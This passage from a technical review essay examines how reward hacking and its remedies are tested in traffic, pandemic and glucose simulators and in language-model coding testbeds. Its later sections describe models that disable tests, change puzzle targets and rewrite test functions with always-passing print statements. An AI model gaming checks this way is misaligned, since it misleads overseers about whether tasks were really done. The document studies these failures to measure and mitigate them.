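Max-Min, from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also changes the reward and needs no judgements, but nobody appears to have compared it directly with PBRR.

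### Learning a reward without running the simulator

PBRR has to train a new policy in every round, and early policies may be dangerous to run outside a simulator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill propose EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which collects preferences without running any policy.

First, two copies of a language model discuss the task, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They choose a few measurable features, such as the share of critical cases and the severity of restrictions, and guess a range for each. EARS then generates hypothetical trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature. A judge chooses between these trajectories, for example between few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under mild rules. EARS uses these choices to learn a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the features is the new reward.

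The paper grades a reward by how well it ranks 500 real trajectories. The score is 1 if the ranking matches the true reward's and about 0 if the two are unrelated. With 2,000 noisy simulated preferences, EARS scored 0.73 in the pandemic environment and 0.74 in the glucose environment, so it put about 87% of pairs in the right order. These scores may be too high, because the simulated judge used a formula that the researchers had fitted to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories. They used this formula because the true reward can't score invented trajectories.

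A second experiment avoids this problem by having a language model judge the pairs from a detailed written description of the goal. EARS then scored 0.84 in glucose, 0.32 in the pandemic and 0.20 in traffic. Rewards that the model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.21 in glucose and 0.17 in traffic.

The paper did not train any policies on these rewards, so its scores can't be compared with PBRR's. The 500 trajectories also came from agents training on the true reward, which had no incentive to block the ramp. A reward could therefore rank all 500 correctly and still favour a policy that blocks the ramp with a stopped car.

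The traffic results show how easily the usual mistake can happen. When the model had no description of the goal, it wrote rewards that agreed fairly well with average speed, the proxy that led to the blocked ramp. The agreement score averaged 0.67 but varied a lot between runs.

The true traffic reward in this paper measures how close the cars' speeds are to a target, rather than commute time, with extra terms for safe gaps and gentle acceleration. Because it squares each car's deviation from the target, one stopped car lowers the reward far more than several slightly slow ones. In the earlier example with 20 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, a target of 30 metres per second gives merging a speed score of 0.78 and blocking the ramp 0.70, whereas average speed ranks blocking higher.

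## How much can three environments show?

PBRR matched or beat every method it was compared with in all three simulators and the tomato gridworld. To check that this wasn't luck, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raised the number of random seeds from three to nine. A seed fixes everything random in a run, including the networks' starting weights, the simulator's chance events and the judge's noisy answers. Changing the seed doesn't change the road, the virus or the proxy reward. Using nine seeds gives a more reliable estimate of how well PBRR works in each environment. A designer with a different problem also needs to know how much PBRR's advantage varies between environments.

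Suppose a remedy's real advantage over a rival varies between environments with standard deviation $\tau$, and that seeds add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If researchers test $E$ environments with $n$ seeds each, the variance of the average advantage they measure is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma^2}{E\,n}.$$

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. If both standard deviations are 10 percentage points, three environments with five seeds each give a standard error of 6.3 points. Using fifty seeds per environment takes ten times as much computing and lowers the standard error only to 5.8 points. Using six environments with five seeds each takes twice as much computing as the original three and lowers it to 4.5 points.

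The formula treats the environments as a random sample of those that matter, but Pan and colleagues chose theirs for variety and complexity. The simulators allow some variation beyond seeds, such as different virtual patients, road layouts and populations. Results that held across 30 patients would be better evidence about insulin dosing than results from 30 seeds on one patient, but they still wouldn't be evidence about traffic.

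### What a clean sweep is worth

The sign test counts a method's wins and ignores their size. If a method is no better than its rival in general, it has an even chance of winning in each environment, so it wins in all three with probability $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight. With the gridworld as a fourth environment, the probability of winning in all four is one in sixteen, which is still above the usual 5% threshold. A method would need five wins out of five to pass.

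When Laidlaw and colleagues applied the chi-squared and KL penalties to state-action pairs, chi-squared did better in all three simulators, even though they tried more weights for KL. If we treat the reported medians as means, chi-squared's lead was between three and five standard errors in each simulator. Based on the variation between seeds, then, chi-squared is probably better in these simulators as they are set up. The three environments are much weaker evidence that it is better in general, because chi-squared would still win in all three one time in eight if neither divergence were better in general.

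Sweeps are also more likely to occur by chance when many methods are compared. Laidlaw's six penalties make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good overall and their order in each simulator were random, one penalty in a given pair would beat the other in all three simulators a quarter of the time, so we would expect about four sweeps. There are five. Penalties on state-action pairs win all five, four against action penalties and one in which chi-squared beats KL. The theory had already favoured occupancy over actions and chi-squared over KL, and this agreement is better evidence than the number of sweeps.

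Three wins out of three don't rule out, at the 95% level, a method that wins in only 37% of environments, because $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. Showing at the same level that a method wins in at least 90% of environments would take 29 straight wins. Even a method that wins in 80% of environments has only about an even chance of winning in all three, so a single loss is a poor reason to drop it.

Researchers could learn more from three simulators by choosing a remedy's settings on two of them and scoring it on the third. Laidlaw's results at every weight make this possible for the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs. Whichever simulator is left out, a weight of 20% of the proxy's standard deviation closes the largest average share of the gap on the other two. This is also the best weight for traffic and for glucose individually, so it carries over well between them. Most of the small gain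 in the pandemic simulator depended on tuning there, since this weight closes 1% of the gap, compared with 11% after tuning.

PBRR has not been tested this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose its learning rate and network size separately for each environment, using comparisons that included runs by an agent trained on the true reward. It is unknown how well PBRR would do in a new environment with settings carried over from the old ones.

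### A suite of harmful proxies

When a proxy is sound, a penalty keeps the agent from improving as much as it could, and every alarm from a detector is false. The later papers can't measure these drawbacks because each of their main proxies leads to reward hacking. The four proxies that did no harm in 2022 would make this possible, but neither paper kept them.

Suppose a share $h$ of the proxies that designers write are harmful. If a remedy gains $B$ on those and loses $C$ on the rest, its average value is

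$$hB-(1-h)C.$$

If the gain is 50 points and the loss is 10, the remedy is worthwhile whenever more than one proxy in six is harmful. If the loss is also 50 points, more than half must be harmful. The suite provides estimates of $B$ but not of $C$. It doesn't provide $h$ either, because Pan and colleagues wrote their nine proxies to study misspecification. Five of the nine were harmful, but that is weak evidence of how often ordinary designers write harmful proxies.

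One way to measure $C$ would be to train on the true reward with the penalty still on. The proxy is then perfect, so $C$ is any shortfall in true reward compared with training without the penalty. I expect $C$ to be largest in the pandemic simulator, where the best policies seem to be far from the government strategies that the reference policy imitates.

Bringing back the harmless proxies would make the test more realistic, but researchers would have to check that they are still harmless. One of them, in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when training ran longer.

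The later papers also narrowed the range of exploits. In their main experiments, each simulator has one proxy and one characteristic exploit: the parked car, the needless lockdown or the withheld insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a second proxy in traffic and the pandemic, but Laidlaw's penalties were tested on only one in each. A remedy may work only because it happens to suit a particular exploit. Action penalties do well on the blocked ramp but might do much worse on two other traffic proxies that did harm in 2022. Testing them on those proxies would give more evidence about exploits, though the traffic proxies would still count as one environment in the sign test.

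### Why a failure can't be traced to its cause

The three simulators differ in many ways at once. The reference policies in the table are Laidlaw's. The other rows come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used Laidlaw's network designs.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 300 | 192 | 5,760 |
| Action | ten continuous values | raise, lower or keep the stage | one continuous dose |
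| Observation | 50 numbers | 312 numbers | 96 numbers |
| Policy network | four layers of 512 units | two layers of 128 units | three recurrent layers of 64 units |
| Reference policy imitates | a model of human drivers | government strategies | an insulin controller |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps, which the other two networks don't do.

With one score per simulator, we can estimate at most three quantities, such as a baseline and the effects of two factors. The table lists five factors, and the exploit itself is a sixth. More seeds would make the three scores more precise but wouldn't help separate the factors.

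Action penalties work in traffic but bring no clear improvement in the pandemic or glucose environments. Run length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because traffic's runs are neither the longest nor the shortest. Traffic's continuous actions can't fully explain it either, because glucose has them too. The reference policy, the exploit or some combination of factors could explain it. Laidlaw's account, that small changes in dose add up, fits glucose well, but the scores alone don't establish it.

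Run length is a misleading measure of how far ahead an agent has to plan, because rewards much more than 100 steps away count for little at the simulators' discount factor. A hundred steps is over three months in the pandemic environment but about eight hours in the glucose environment.

It is also unclear why PBRR's repaired reward eventually made policies worse under longer training in glucose but not in the other two simulators. Glucose is the only one with a recurrent network and the only one where the judge compares parts of runs. It also has the longest runs, and its proxy penalises insulin that the patient needs. Any of these could be responsible.

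To separate such causes, researchers would have to vary one factor within one simulator and hold everything else fixed. Pan and colleagues did this to study reward hacking itself, changing the precision of the accelerations in traffic and the amount of testing in the pandemic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR the same way by replacing its reference policy with a random one.

The same approach could explain why action penalties fail. Glucose is a good place to start, because the gap between action and occupancy penalties is largest there. The experiment could go like this:

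1. Keep the patient, both rewards, the network and the amount of training fixed.
2. Start with the reference policy that imitates the insulin controller, then make worse versions by replacing 10% or 20% of its doses with random ones. Laidlaw and colleagues weakened their gridworld reference in the same way.
3. For each version, train agents with an action penalty and with an occupancy penalty, using the full range of weights.
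4. Restore the original reference policy and repeat the comparison with doses rounded to three levels, then with runs of one day in place of 20.

If the action penalty falls further behind only when the reference policy gets worse, the quality of the reference policy is a likely cause of the gap. The reference policy and the agent trained on the true reward would have to be scored again at every setting, because the percentages depend on both scores. Otherwise a change in the scale could be mistaken for a change in how well the mitigation works.

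Changing one factor at a time would miss combinations, such as a poor reference policy that does damage only in long runs. Two levels of each of the three factors make eight versions of the simulator. With two penalties, seven weights and five seeds, that is 560 training runs. Agents trained on the bare proxy and on the true reward add another 80. The total of 640 is about twice as many runs as Laidlaw's comparison needed in one simulator, so the experiment is feasible. It would explain the failure only in glucose, and repeating it in traffic would show whether the same explanation holds there.

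### What transfers to language models

The suite's clearest result about penalties is that those based on state-action occupancy work better than those based on actions. This result doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbot training, where the model answers a single prompt and the two penalties are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ when developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

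Whether they diverge depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the state is the whole transcript so far, including every reply from a user or a tool. The trained model and the reference model face the same probabilities for those replies, given the same transcript, so the probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

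This is the same kind of product as in Laidlaw's result for single tokens, so the two KL penalties again agree. Laidlaw's proof assumes a deterministic environment, but the cancellation works even if the tools respond at random, so adding tools alone does not make the penalties differ.

The KL penalties can differ if many transcripts lead to the same state. For a coding agent, the state could be the contents of the files it edits. An occupancy penalty on those files would depend on what the agent did to the code, not on how it phrased its commands. The suite gives developers a reason to try such a penalty, but no evidence that it would work. ORPO's discriminator would have to compare whole collections of files instead of the 50 numbers that describe the traffic.

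### Newer testbeds

Researchers have also built testbeds for language models that score proxy and true reward separately. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test that checks its answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An answer that earns only the proxy reward counts as reward hacking.

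This definition needs no reference policy and applies to single answers, so the researchers can report how often a model hacks. In the suite, they can only compare a policy's average true reward with a threshold.

Countdown-Code can also be used to study where hacking comes from. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the real task, so they could serve as the harmless cases that the suite lacks. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated but got through filtering because they passed the test. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

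Next, they varied the contamination in fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples. In all three models tested, hacking increased more slowly with 5% contamination than with 10% or 20%. Set size therefore can't explain the difference, but the share and the number of cheating examples still rise together. A comparison with the larger set suggests that the share matters. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% after 100 among 2,000. The amount of clean training also differed, so this is not conclusive.

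One environment can also contain several exploits. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Protecting only the test file would stop the first exploit but not the second.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) come closer to the single-factor experiment described above. They trained two language models on medium and hard programming problems and allowed the models to rewrite the function that runs the tests. At first the models wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly, had little success, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass. This pattern held across five seeds for both models.

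To find the cause, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking, which supports the explanation that they hack when honest solutions earn too little reward. When the problems were easier, one of the two models stayed honest throughout.

They also measure a remedy's effects on hacking and on programming ability separately. They test how often a model hacks while it can rewrite the tests, then remove that access and test how well it programs. If a remedy stopped hacking by making the model a worse programmer, the second test would show it.

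These testbeds also have artificial features. Wu and Tang acknowledge that blocking access to the tests is generally simpler than their remedy, and they describe their set-up as a stress test that doesn't represent production systems. The models in both papers are small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

More importantly for penalties, the model gives only one response to each prompt in both testbeds, so they can't be used to compare action penalties with occupancy penalties. They have no equivalent of slightly low insulin doses whose effects add up over days, or of an epidemic that develops differently each time under the same policy. Their true rewards also mostly separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas the traffic reward distinguishes a slow merge from a blocked ramp. The older suite is still the better test of remedies meant for long sequences of decisions, random events and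 continuous control.

### The case for a small suite

A larger suite would be useful only if its true rewards were reliable. Khalifa and colleagues point out that true rewards in advanced coding environments are expensive and depend on judgement, while ordinary maths problems leave no room for an exploit. The traffic, pandemic and glucose environments avoid both problems because a formula computes the true reward and the proxy leaves plenty of room for hacking. Adding 20 environments with doubtful true rewards could make the sign test look more convincing while making the conclusions less reliable.

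The simulators are also more realistic than many earlier test environments. Earlier experiments often used video games or small grids, such as a three-by-three boat race. Pan and colleagues took simulators that researchers had built to study real problems, and looked for tasks where a designer has to balance several goals. A remedy that works in these environments has at least been shown to work with noisy observations and complicated dynamics, although the three environments aren't a representative sample.

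Shared code also helps, because it leaves fewer accidental differences between Laidlaw's experiments and the later ones on PBRR. But any mistake in the code probably affects both. The glucose reversal shows how easily a change can go unnoticed when later researchers reuse a benchmark.

The main effects are far larger than the noise. In Laidlaw's experiments, the agent trained on the traffic proxy alone scored about 16 between-seed standard deviations below the reference policy. In glucose the difference was over 300 standard deviations. In the pandemic environment it was only 2.5, but with five seeds that is between five and six standard errors.

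One clear case is enough to prove that something can happen, and effects this large provide one. In the glucose environment, an action penalty did not improve on a safe policy at any of 21 weights. More environments would help estimate how common such failures are.
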